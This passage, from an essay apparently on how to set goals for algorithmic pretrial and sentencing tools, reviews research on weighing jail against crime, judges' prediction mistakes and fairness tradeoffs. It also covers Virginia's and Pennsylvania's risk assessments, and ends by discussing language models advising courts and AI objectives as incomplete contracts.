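In this invented example, judges jail 300 of every 1,000 defendants, and the people they release commit 70 offences. A more accurate program might offer the following options.

| People jailed | Offences by those released | Extra people jailed for each further offence prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | |
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 70 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 50 | 5 |
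| 400 | 38 | 8.3 |

The table leaves out the judges' results because the program can always do better. It can jail 300 people with only 50 offences, or only 200 people with 70 offences. But the table doesn't show which row to choose, because that depends on how many more people someone would jail to prevent one offence. Someone willing to jail four would stop at 200, someone willing to jail six would stop at 300, and someone willing to jail ten would go on to 400, which is more than the judges jail now.

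The two New York figures are different points on a curve like this one. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest suggests that a place with an overstretched jail might use the program to release people, while one that gives priority to reducing crime might keep jailing as many as before. A government could also use the forecasts to jail more people.

### Asking people to compare jail with crime

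American constitutional law permits detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, but it provides no method for comparing them. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, interpret this to mean that detention must at least prevent more harm than it causes. They tried to measure both harms with a survey. In some questions, respondents estimated how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a particular crime. In others, they chose between the two, for example between spending a month in jail and being burgled.

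Economists more often ask how much people would pay to avoid a harm. Mayson, Stevenson and their co-authors point out in Inquest, an online magazine about reducing imprisonment, that the answers depend on how much money people have. Asking people to compare two harms directly avoids this problem. It also makes them imagine being both the prisoner and the victim, which resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

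The table below gives the median answers, meaning the middle ones when all the answers are put in order. The last column shows what they imply.

| Crime | Jail time that is equally bad | Crimes a 30-day detention must prevent to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Aggravated assault | 1 month | 1 |

People of different races, genders and social classes gave very similar answers, as did crime victims. So did people who had been in jail, which makes it less likely that respondents imagined jail as worse than it is.

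These answers imply an extremely high threshold for detention. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, jailing someone for a month to prevent such an assault is worthwhile only if that person is almost certain to commit it. No existing tool can identify such people. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such arrest.

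Rearrest figures miss some offences, so the true risk may be higher. If only one violent offence in four led to an arrest, the risk would be 10%, and a court would still impose ten months of jail to prevent a harm equivalent to one month in jail.

A court that jails everyone in that group anyway implies, on the 2.5% figure, that a defendant's suffering counts for less than one-fortieth as much as a victim's. When Stevenson and Mayson wrote, almost 500,000 people were awaiting trial in American jails on a typical day. Some were there because they could not afford bail or might not return to court, but Stevenson and Mayson suspect that officials also give defendants' welfare less weight. They argue that the presumption of innocence makes this hard to justify, though they admit that it can seem unjust to give a defendant the same weight as a person he has credibly threatened.

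### Whether the survey can support its conclusion

The median answers do not cover murder or rape, the crimes that people may most want detention to prevent. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a murder is as bad as 50 years (600 months) in jail, and that a defendant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of committing one in the next month. Removing that risk is worth 600/5,000, or about an eighth of a month in jail, which adds to the case for detention but is far from enough to justify a month of it. But if a man has a 1 in 100 chance of killing his former partner in that month, removing the risk is worth six months in jail, so detaining him for one month easily passes the test. Leaving out these crimes therefore affects the conclusion much more for a few defendants than for most. The gap is also hard to fill with another survey question, because nobody can report from experience how bad it is to be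 murdered.

The survey also leaves out harm to everyone except the victim and the prisoner. Crime frightens neighbours and costs the state money, but jail has wider effects too, and Stevenson and Mayson doubt that counting all these effects would change the main result. The size of the gap supports their view. If 40 months in jail prevent an assault that is as bad as one month in jail, the assault's wider effects would have to be 39 times as bad as its effect on the victim to make up the difference, even if jail had no wider effects. If the gap were smaller, as with the man who may kill his former partner, the omitted effects could more easily change the answer.

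A deeper objection is that nobody may trade a person's liberty for other people's safety, whatever the balance of harms. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view, but they take existing law as given, and existing law allows the trade. In practice, both views would lead courts to detain fewer people. But if the median survey respondent had thought a year in jail no worse than a burglary, the survey test would permit a great deal of detention, while a person with a right not to be jailed for a future crime would still have that right. The test is best used as a minimum condition, since it rules out detention that does more harm than it prevents, which existing law cannot justify on its own terms, but detention that passes may still violate a right.

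Medians also don't show how much people disagree. Up to half of the respondents thought a month in jail was less bad than an aggravated assault, and a rule for combining different people's weights would need its own justification.

### A limit on sentences

Bambauer and Roth (2021), in *From Damage Caps to Decarceration*, had already used a similar survey to ask when a criminal sentence is excessive. They measured the harm of a crime by the time in prison a potential victim would accept to avoid it. They then borrowed a limit from civil law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million in damages meant to punish, on top of $1 million to compensate for the harm. The court indicated that a punitive award ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Bambauer and Roth propose the same presumption for prison sentences, so that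 a thief is as well protected from excessive punishment as a company that cheats a customer.

They report initial results in which some crimes routinely lead to sentences grossly out of proportion to the harm. If a burglary is as bad as one day in jail, as Stevenson and Mayson's figures suggest, a ten-to-one limit would allow a sentence of about ten days. The nine months that a retributive judge might give the 19-year-old burglar would be about 270 times the harm.

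This approach links a crime to an absolute amount of punishment, which retributive theories usually fail to do. But the survey measures only the harm, not the offender's culpability. The number ten comes from a court's view of punitive damages, and a limit of three or thirty would also fit the survey answers.

### What judges' decisions reveal

Surveys record what people say about choices they don't have to make. Judges make such choices every day, so a designer might try to work out the weights from their decisions. A judge who releases a defendant with a 40% risk seems to have a threshold above 40%. But the same decision could have at least three explanations:

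| Explanation | Judge's estimate of the risk | Actual risk, given all the facts | Judge's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| She puts a high value on liberty | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| She underestimates the risk | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| She knows something that is not in the records | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Only the first judge has the values that the decision seems to show. If a designer gave the second judge's program a threshold of 50%, it would release many people she wants to detain.

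Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that a judge's values cannot be separated from her prediction mistakes without further assumptions. If she may care about every fact in the record, or if the people she detained might have behaved in any way, some set of values will explain whatever she does. He therefore assumes that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, affect how much the judge minds detaining someone, and that everything else, such as a record of missed court dates, affects only her forecast. He also assumes that the random assignment of cases limits how risky the detained people could have been.

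To see how the limit works, suppose lenient judges release 90 of 100 defendants with similar records, and 9 of the 90 miss court. Even if all 10 people in jail would have missed court too, the total would be only 19. A stricter judge releases 70 of another 100 similar defendants, and 4 of the 70 miss court. That leaves at most 15 who would have missed court among the 30 she detained, so their risk was at most 50%.

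Now suppose she also releases defendants of the same race and age but with different records, and 60% of them miss court. She has detained people whose risk is at most 50% and released people whose risk is 60%. No threshold explains both choices, even if she had private information. If she used that information correctly, the average risk would be below her threshold among the people she released and above it among those she detained.

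Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 busiest judges in the New York data, who had heard 243,118 cases in total. After correcting for false alarms from testing many judges at once, they found that between 20% and 32% of the judges (five to eight people) made decisions that no permitted set of values could explain, depending on which characteristics the judges might care about. These figures are minimum estimates of the share of judges who make mistakes. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, wrongly presented the 20% as a gain in accuracy from replacing judges with algorithms.

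The clearest mistakes all concerned defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, and most involved black defendants. Judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle of the range, every judge's decisions were consistent with some set of values. The test detects only mistakes too large for any set of values to explain, so the judges may still have forecast those cases badly.

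The test may also count a judge's values as mistakes. Suppose a defendant cares for a sick parent, which makes him more likely to miss court but also makes the judge more reluctant to jail him. The records do not mention the parent, so the judge appears to release a risky man for no reason. Rambachan and Ludwig accept that a judge who fails the test might have values outside their list. They did allow for judges who care separately about missed court dates, violent crime and other crime, and at least 20% of judges still failed. Their data predate New York's 2019 bail reforms, which changed when judges could set bail.

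Even if a government knows that some judges make mistakes, it has to decide how much weight to give a needless detention against a missed court date before it can decide whether a program should replace a judge. Rambachan estimates that automating only the decisions at the extremes, where the mistakes occur, would do at least as well as the judges and could improve the worst plausible result by up to 20%. Automating all of a judge's decisions could make that result up to 25% worse, depending on the weight chosen.

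### When judges overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures judges' forecasting skill without needing to know their values. It studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. For each judge, it estimates what would happen if the algorithm released the same share of defendants as the judge. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people will do as well as the algorithm does at her release rate, while one who picks the wrong people to release will do worse.

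They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the share of people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it did not have. In a survey, these judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

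The less accurate judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. Fear is a more plausible explanation than a sudden drop in how much they valued liberty, but a designer who inferred their values from their decisions would conclude that they valued it less.

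Angelova and colleagues assume that judges are trying to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law in that city requires. A judge with a different aim might therefore look unskilled. But the results were similar when they counted only violent crime, or weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society, so most of the poor results probably come from bad forecasts. The best 10% of judges might be a more useful source of weights than judges in general, but being able to tell who is risky doesn't mean they put the right value on liberty.

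### Fairness measures contain weights too

A designer who has decided how many detentions are justified to prevent one offence may still have to decide how to divide the mistakes between groups. COMPAS risk scores, for example, could not mean the same thing for Black and white defendants and also have equal error rates for both.

Suppose a tool gives everyone in two groups of 1,000 people either a high or a low score. In both groups, 60% of people with high scores reoffend and 20% of people with low scores do, so a score means the same thing in each group. But 500 people reoffend in group A and 300 in group B.

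| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low score, reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 60% | 14% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 10% | 50% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high score as a person in group B who also would not reoffend. This is because group A has more people with high scores, and 40% of people with high scores do not reoffend. The tool treats the same score the same way in both groups.

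The general reason is a short formula. Let r be the share of a group who reoffend, t the share of reoffenders who get a high score, and f the share of non-reoffenders who get one. Among people with high scores, the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders is

r/(1 − r) × t/f.

If a risk tool has the same error rates in two groups that reoffend at different rates, a high score implies a different chance of reoffending in each group. For example, suppose the tool gives high scores to 80% of people who go on to reoffend and 20% of people who don't, in both groups. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend, then 80% of people with high scores reoffend in group A but only 63% in group B. The difference disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the tool makes no mistakes.

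Suppose a court uses the original scores to detain people but wants non-reoffenders in both groups to have the same chance of detention, 40%. It can do this by releasing 250 of the 750 people with high scores in group A and detaining 225 of the 750 people with low scores in group B, as well as everyone there with a high score. The results change as follows:

| | Detain everyone with a high score | Give non-reoffenders equal chances |
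|---|---|---|
| People detained | 1,000 | 975 |
| Reoffenders detained | 600 | 495 |
| Non-reoffenders detained | 400 | 480 |

Under the equal-chances rule, the court releases people in group A with a 60% risk and detains people in group B with a 20% risk. If every offence does the same harm, that makes sense only if detaining someone in group A counts as at least three times as bad as detaining someone in group B. A single threshold for everybody treats detention as equally bad in both groups, but it gives no weight to harmless people in group A bearing far more of the mistaken detentions.

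Either set of weights could be defensible. If police records exaggerate the risk in group A, releasing more of its members may correct an error. If the records are accurate, a court might still want to avoid concentrating wrongful detentions in one community, even though this would allow more offences, whose victims may live in the same community. The loss of crime prevention also varies with the measure and the place. In the New York simulation, limiting the black and Hispanic share of people in jail lost only a small part of the program's gain, while equal chances in this invented example released 105 more reoffenders.

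## What happened when legislatures set the goal: Virginia and Pennsylvania

Surveys and past decisions can inform the choice between liberty and safety, and a legislature can make that choice by law. In 1994 Virginia's legislature set a numerical target for keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment. Judges in both states kept the final say over sentences, and researchers have found no fall in imprisonment from either state's tool.

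### Virginia's target of 25%

Virginia's 1994 reform abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. Legislators expected this to fill the state's prisons, so they directed the new sentencing commission to study whether a statistical tool could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders heading for custody. Courts could then give those offenders alternatives to prison. The commission had a tool by 1996, tried it in pilot courts from 1997 and introduced it statewide in July 2002 for felony larceny, fraud and drug cases (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, *2025 Annual Report*). Virginia was the first state to build such a tool into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020).

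The legislature's target set a fixed share of offenders, while the bail rule p > c/h sets a fixed level of risk, so they can lead to different decisions. If drug offenders as a group became more dangerous, the lowest-risk 25% would be more dangerous too, and the target would still favour alternatives to prison for all of them. If the group became safer, the target would leave some people who posed little risk in prison. The figure came from a need for prison beds, not from comparing the harm of prison with the harm of crime.

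To build the tool, the commission analysed 1,500 randomly chosen nonviolent offenders and looked for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. According to Stevenson and Doleac, who later evaluated the tool, the resulting checklist gave points for age, gender, employment, marital status, the current offence and criminal history. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added nine. On those two facts alone, a 25-year-old who had never been locked up scored higher than a 50-year-old who had been locked up five times.

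The commission set the threshold to pick out the lowest-risk 25%, then raised it by three points in July 2004 so that more people qualified. If an offender scored below the threshold, whoever completed the forms ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front sheet. The alternative could be probation, treatment or, for someone facing more than a year in prison under the guidelines, a shorter term in a local jail.

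Virginia's legislature gave the commission a target but did not require judges to meet it. Judges have to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. When the box recommending an alternative to custody was ticked, both the alternative and the usual term of custody counted as within the guidelines, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

### What the tool changed

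Stevenson and Doleac published a working paper on the tool in 2019 and a journal article in 2024. They first asked whether judges paid attention to the recommendations. People who score just below the threshold closely resemble those just above it, but only those below it get a recommendation for an alternative, so a sudden change in sentences at the threshold is probably an effect of the recommendation. Those just above the threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The article's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The tool also seems to have affected people far from the threshold. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth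 with the highest.

To find the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants the tool covered with those it did not, before and after July 2002. If custody had fallen equally in both groups, something other than the tool would probably have been the cause. They found no net change in custody or sentence length for the defendants it covered.

This is possible because judges also reacted when the tool made no recommendation. Suppose that without the tool they would spare 24 of every 100 defendants from custody, 12 below the threshold and 12 above it. With the tool, they might spare 16 below the threshold and eight above it. Eight people's sentences would change, but the total would still be 24. Virginia's tool was supposed only to make sentences more lenient, but judges could take the lack of a recommendation to mean that the tool had marked the defendant as dangerous.

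Even if the number of people in custody stayed the same, crime should have fallen, because the people in custody were now riskier. The two versions of the study agree that this did not happen, but they differ in some details:

| | 2019 working paper | 2024 article and its appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect on the chance of custody | No detectable change | Up 1 point, could easily be chance |
| New felony conviction within three years | Up about 1 point, unlikely to be chance | Up 0.8 points, could be chance |
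| Chance of custody for the young, compared with older defendants | Up 4 points | Up 4 to 5 points |
| If judges had always followed the tool | Much harsher for the young | Much harsher for the young, but less incarceration overall |

On her social media page, Stevenson (2025) writes that the results rule out even small declines in reoffending. This is right for new convictions, where the margin of error in the appendix excludes a fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points. New felony charges are more common and harder to estimate, and a fall of about 1 point, from a rate of 33%, remains possible. When Stevenson and Doleac counted three years from release instead of from sentencing, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. None of these figures is close to the large gains that simulations of risk tools had predicted.

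Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of one possible explanation, that custody made the riskier offenders more likely to offend afterwards. People just above the threshold, who spent more time in custody, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven.

Weak forecasts are a more plausible part of the answer. Given one randomly chosen offender who was reconvicted and one who was not, Virginia's tool scores the reconvicted offender higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac's machine learning model used more information but reached only 59%. Both scores still contain some information. Among offenders who avoided custody, reconviction was about 14 percentage points more common in the tenth rated riskiest than in the tenth rated safest. It is less clear how much of this judges already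 knew from reading the file.

Judges also seem to have lost interest in the tool. The jump in sentences at the threshold was largest in the first two years and then mostly faded. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half the judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." *Assessing Risk* points out that Virginia publishes its tool, so secrecy, a common complaint about COMPAS, cannot explain this reluctance.

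### Longer sentences on paper, shorter ones in court

Virginia's legislature asked for a tool for sex offenders in 1999, and the courts began using it in July 2001. The tool can only permit longer sentences. A score of 28 or more raises the top of the guidelines range by 50%, and higher scores raise it by 100% or 300%.

People just above the lowest threshold received sentences 34% longer than those just below it. But the 2019 paper found that after the tool was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24% on average. The reductions for people with low scores must have outweighed the increases for the rest.

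Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. A judge who is lenient to a rapist risks public anger if the rapist attacks someone else, and several judges told them that a tool's second opinion would help. They call this the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after an offender whom American political advertisements made notorious in the 1980s. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that judges learnt how rarely sex offenders are caught reoffending, because the score ranks offenders without giving a rate of reoffending. It remains a guess, since nobody has tested it directly.

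Judges can still impose the added punishment but rarely do. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 61 people sentenced under the rape guidelines in the year to June 2025 had scores high enough to extend their sentencing range. None of them received a sentence in the added part of the range, although about six received sentences above it.

### How 49% relates to 25%

The commission replaced the original tool for nonviolent offenders after a study that ended in 2012. Virginia now has one tool for drug offenders and another for larceny and fraud offenders. In the year to June 2025, courts assessed 4,225 people using these tools. The tools recommended an alternative for 49% of them, and judges gave 49.3% of those people an alternative.

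At first sight, Virginia recommends alternatives for twice as many people as the legislature wanted. But the percentages have different bases. The tools exclude anyone with a current or past conviction for a violent felony, anyone who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine and anyone who faces a mandatory term of custody. They also exclude people for whom the guidelines already recommend probation. Only 40% of nonviolent offenders were eligible, so the shares look very different when the base includes everyone:

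| Year to June 2025 | Share of people assessed | Share of all nonviolent offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for an alternative | 49% | 20% |
| Recommended and given an alternative | 24% | 10% |
| Recommended and given an alternative with no jail term in place of prison | 16% | 6% |

The legislature's 25% target was a share of drug and property offenders heading for custody. That group is larger than the group assessed, because it includes offenders with violent records, but smaller than the full group of nonviolent offenders, because it leaves out those heading for probation. The comparable share of recommendations is therefore between 20% and 49%, and could be close to the target.

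The rate of recommendations was also high before 2013. In Stevenson and Doleac's data on the original tool, white defendants facing prison were 11 percentage points, or 26%, more likely to be rated low-risk than black defendants with the same recommended sentence, which implies rates of roughly 53% and 42%. Raising the threshold in 2004 may have added some recommendations, and so may the newer tools, but the share of assessed people with a recommendation was already well above 25% before 2013.

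Virginia's tool should be judged by its net effect, and the best estimate of that, from the years around 2002, is about zero. The state has almost exactly met its target if we count everyone who receives a recommended alternative, now 24% of the people assessed, but this count overstates the tool's success. A third of those people go to jail instead of prison, and judges would have given some of the others probation without any tool.

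### If judges had always followed the tool

Judges regularly departed from the recommendations in favour of younger defendants. Both above and below the threshold, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive an alternative than older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence. In the appendix's comparison, which also allows for differences between judges, the younger defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter. Adding Stevenson and Doleac's own forecast of reoffending made almost no difference to that figure. The judges were therefore probably treating youth as a reason for leniency, as courts have long done, and not just identifying young people who were less likely to reoffend than their scores suggested.

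The tool still left young defendants worse off. Once courts had it, young defendants' chance of custody, relative to that of older defendants, rose by about 4 percentage points, and their relative sentences grew by about 12%. Judges' discretion prevented most of the increase that the tool would otherwise have caused. The 2019 paper estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation and otherwise ignored age, young defendants' relative chance of custody would have risen by 15 percentage points and their relative sentences by about 50%.

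"Following the tool" can mean several things, because it recommended alternatives without saying which. It also made no recommendation at all for people above the threshold. The appendix tries four definitions:

| What happens to each defendant | Chance of custody overall | Chance of custody for the young, relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone below the threshold avoids custody | Down 19 points | Up 12 points |
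| Those below the threshold avoid jail, or get 12 months in jail instead of prison | Down 7 points | Up 8 points |
| The same, and those above it get the average sentence for their score and recommended sentence | Up 5 points | Up 11 points |
| Everyone below the threshold avoids custody, and those above it get the average sentence | Down 7 points | Up 16 points |

The one increase in overall custody is probably a side effect of averaging. If judges jail nine of ten similar people and release the tenth, the average sentence is above zero, so all ten go to jail in the simulation. When the simulation changes only the sentences of people below the threshold, custody falls by 7 to 19 points. Stevenson and Doleac therefore say in their 2024 article that strict adherence would have had benefits as well as drawbacks, a point missing from the 2019 paper.

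Every version treats young people more harshly. The simulations also assume that prosecutors and defence lawyers would behave as they did before. But if the tool guaranteed probation to anyone below the threshold, a prosecutor might insist on a charge that the tool did not cover.

### Did judges defeat the goal or repair it?

Judges arguably defeated a legitimate goal. Elected legislators had decided that too many low-risk people were taking up prison beds, and they had a clear public reason for wanting those beds. Judges then gave custodial sentences to 56% of the people the tool recommended for alternatives. They also became harsher towards people without a recommendation, which the legislature had not asked for. Their concern for young defendants does not explain this. The tool recommended only leniency and set no limit on how many people a judge could spare from custody, so a judge who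 spared a 20-year-old with a high score could also spare a 45-year-old with a low score.

The argument in the judges' favour is that they were taking account of blame, which the tool left out. The legislature wanted alternatives for low-risk offenders, but it never repealed the principle that a sentence should reflect blame. The tool also added points for youth, which judges usually treat as a reason for mercy. Judges were more likely to give alternatives to unemployed defendants than to others with the same score, although the tool added points for unemployment. The commission later came to share part of this view, since the tools it introduced after 2012 no longer use employment or marital status.

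A legal argument also supports this reading. The legislature has made some minimum sentences mandatory and could have made the recommendations binding too, but it left judges free to refuse them. One could say that it enacted both a goal and a check on that goal, and that judges used the check when they refused the recommendations.

Each reading seems right about a different group of defendants. Judges who spared young people with high scores were correcting a real omission in the tool, and they did little to hinder the legislature's aim of emptying beds. Jailing older people with low scores did work against that aim, and nobody has found a value missing from the tool that would justify most of those decisions. Some refusals to follow the tool's recommendation may not reflect a judge's values. Research that Stevenson and Doleac cite suggests judges are more likely to follow a recommendation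 if their county has somewhere to send people, such as a mental health programme. Lawyers also settle many sentences in plea agreements, which a judge then approves or rejects.

Discretion let judges protect young defendants, but it also let them treat black defendants more harshly, so it was not simply a corrective. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The tool did not change racial disparities across the state. But the 2019 paper found that in the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but are reluctant to generalise from it, because judges who respond strongly to a tool may differ from other judges in other ways.

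Virginia could require judges to give written reasons for refusing a recommended alternative, as they must already do when they depart from the guidelines. This would make it easier to tell whether judges were defeating the legislature's goal or correcting it. Reasons such as "no treatment place available" would point to a need for funding, while reasons about blame would suggest that the tool's objective was incomplete. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk assessment can carry out a policy unless judges face a meaningful penalty for deviating. Virginia's judges did not face even the mild penalty of having to explain a refusal.

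### Pennsylvania's years of consultation

Pennsylvania's legislature began with a less specific instruction. In 2010 it ordered the state's sentencing commission, a legislative agency, to develop a risk assessment that would help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. The commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that when the commission asked for comments, it received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, nearly all of them hostile. They came from academics, local campaigners and national organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Many critics said that the tool would reproduce racial bias in the records it relied on. County probation officers objected that it would create work for departments that were already overloaded.

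The commission's staff told Pruss that they had no choice about whether to build a tool, because the law required one. They could change only its design, and they changed a good deal of it:

- They replaced rearrest with reconviction as the target variable, after critics objected to the use of arrest records.
- They stopped showing judges the risk score. An earlier version had displayed the score and a chart of where the defendant stood among other offenders.
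- They dropped a separate forecast of violent crime and made it harder to be rated high-risk.

The last two changes followed a review that the commission requested from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. The reviewers found too many false alarms in the forecast of violence. They also recommended removing gender from the tool and abolishing the high-risk category, which was inaccurate, but the commission did neither. Pruss criticises the reviewers for assessing accuracy and fairness without asking whether judges would use the tool. Some of their projections assumed that all judges would use it.

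The commission adopted the tool in 2019 by seven votes to two, and courts began using it in July 2020. The tool gives each offender between 0 and 18 points for age, gender, type of offence, earlier convictions and any juvenile record. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. But the judge sees only a box on the guidelines form, marked "Additional Information" if the offender's risk is low or high and "NA" if it is in between.

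"Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the offender's background. The commission hoped these reports would lead judges to choose more alternatives to prison. Hiding the score addressed the complaint that a number would prejudice judges, but it also withheld most of the tool's information from them, since the same words appear for offenders rated lowest and highest risk.

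The tool could now change a sentence only if the judge noticed the box, ordered a report she would not otherwise have ordered, found something new in it, and changed her mind as a result. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the box would affect one sentence in 16.

### Why judges ignored it

Pruss interviewed 23 officials, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties. (Her breakdown of 15 judges, three probation officers and four current or former commission staff adds up to 22.) Only two of the judges regularly looked at the tool's recommendation, and neither could remember it ever leading them to order a report. Five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless".

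Many of the people Pruss interviewed did not know how the tool worked or where to find it. One asked whether the information would arrive in "a winter weather alert". Another did not believe the county used the tool, and rang a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. The disruption may not fully explain the confusion, because one judge was attending an online training session in the background while talking to Pruss.

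Judges who did understand the tool still had little reason to follow its advice to order a pre-sentence report. Some already ordered reports after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half said the reports were not helpful, since in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk offender who is in jail awaiting a short sentence may keep him there longer than the sentence would. One judge refused to let defendants wait another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

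Most of the judges followed the sentencing guidelines and wanted more data, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending, so hostility to statistics does not seem to be the main reason for ignoring the tool. Four were enthusiastic about other risk assessments, but only one of those four regularly consulted this one. Some preferred a more detailed assessment that their county already put in its reports. About half the judges did worry that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Several thought that their own experience was a better guide.

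Fifteen judges are a small sample, and only 17% of those Pruss approached took part. But the sample is probably biased in the tool's favour, because judges who know about risk assessment are more likely to agree to an interview about it. The commission's own statistics are consistent with the interviews. Its first analysis found that judges had not ordered reports more often since the tool was introduced and that sentencing had not changed.

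The consultation removed several features that critics disliked, but it did not win them over. Many opposed any forecast of reoffending at sentencing, and the commission had no power to drop the forecast altogether. Probation officers wanted more staff or less work and got neither, though the surge in reports that one of them had feared never came. Each concession also made the tool less informative for judges, the only people who could make it work.

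For opponents this was a partial success. The Philadelphia organiser Hannah Sassaman said after the vote that the final tool would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier versions. If the original tool would have lengthened sentences for black offenders, a tool that nobody uses is better. But developing an unused tool is expensive and achieves nothing, and Pruss objects that it gives the impression that the state has acted on mass incarceration.

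Pruss concludes that states should abandon risk assessment tools, because they take up scarce resources and have shown no benefits in practice. She prefers measures that do not depend on individual judges agreeing with the policy, such as abolishing cash bail or releasing elderly prisoners. Her evidence is a good argument against spending another decade on an advisory tool like Pennsylvania's. It is weaker against a tool that judges must follow, because neither state tried one. The Virginia simulations suggest that such a tool could reduce imprisonment, though partly at the expense of young people.

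Pennsylvania's risk assessment tool is established in law, but no one has been able to show that it has changed any defendant's sentence. The legislature's mandate is section 2154.7 of Title 42 of the state's statutes, and the version that the commission adopted in 2019 is chapter 305 of Title 204 of the state's administrative code. In August 2023, Stevenson and Doleac's appendix still cited the mandate as the basis for counting Pennsylvania among the 27 states that use risk assessment in sentencing.

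## Giving the goal in words instead of numbers

Virginia's tool gave each offender a score, and judges often departed from its advice, partly because the score left out how much blame a young person deserves. A language model can advise a court without a score, so nobody has to decide beforehand how many points to assign for youth. The court can give the model the statute, the sentencing guideline and the case file, and ask it in ordinary English to recommend a sentence that follows them.

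Such a model can also use facts that no checklist covers. In the case of the 19-year-old burglar, it could consider that an older man pressured him into the crime. But nobody can look up how much that fact counted in its recommendation.

### Where a model's goals come from

A language model's goals come from at least three places:

- Text. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. It picks up ideas about law from the judgments, textbooks and news reports in that collection.
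- Further training. Developers reward the kinds of answer they prefer. Some write down principles for the model's behaviour and use them to decide which answers to reward.
- Instructions. A court, or the company that sells it a product, writes a standing instruction that the model receives along with each case file.

A judge could read the standing instruction in a few minutes, and the developer's principles too if the developer publishes them. These are not enough to predict a recommendation, because it also depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, none of which is labelled as the weight on desert or on public protection. Virginia's checklist, by contrast, showed exactly how many points being young added.

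Numerical objectives are still involved, because training works by raising a score. The developer chooses that score long before a court sees the model.

A court can test how much weight a model gives a fact by running the same case hundreds of times and changing only that fact, which it cannot do with a judge. If the burglar's recommended term fell from nine months to seven when his age changed from 30 to 19, the model would be giving youth some weight, whatever reasons it wrote down.

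### Contracts that leave things out

People have long relied on incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective with a contract. Even a contract that looks complete, such as a farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out terms that both sides assume. They understand that the farmer does not have to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and that the buyer does not have to pay for rotten peas.

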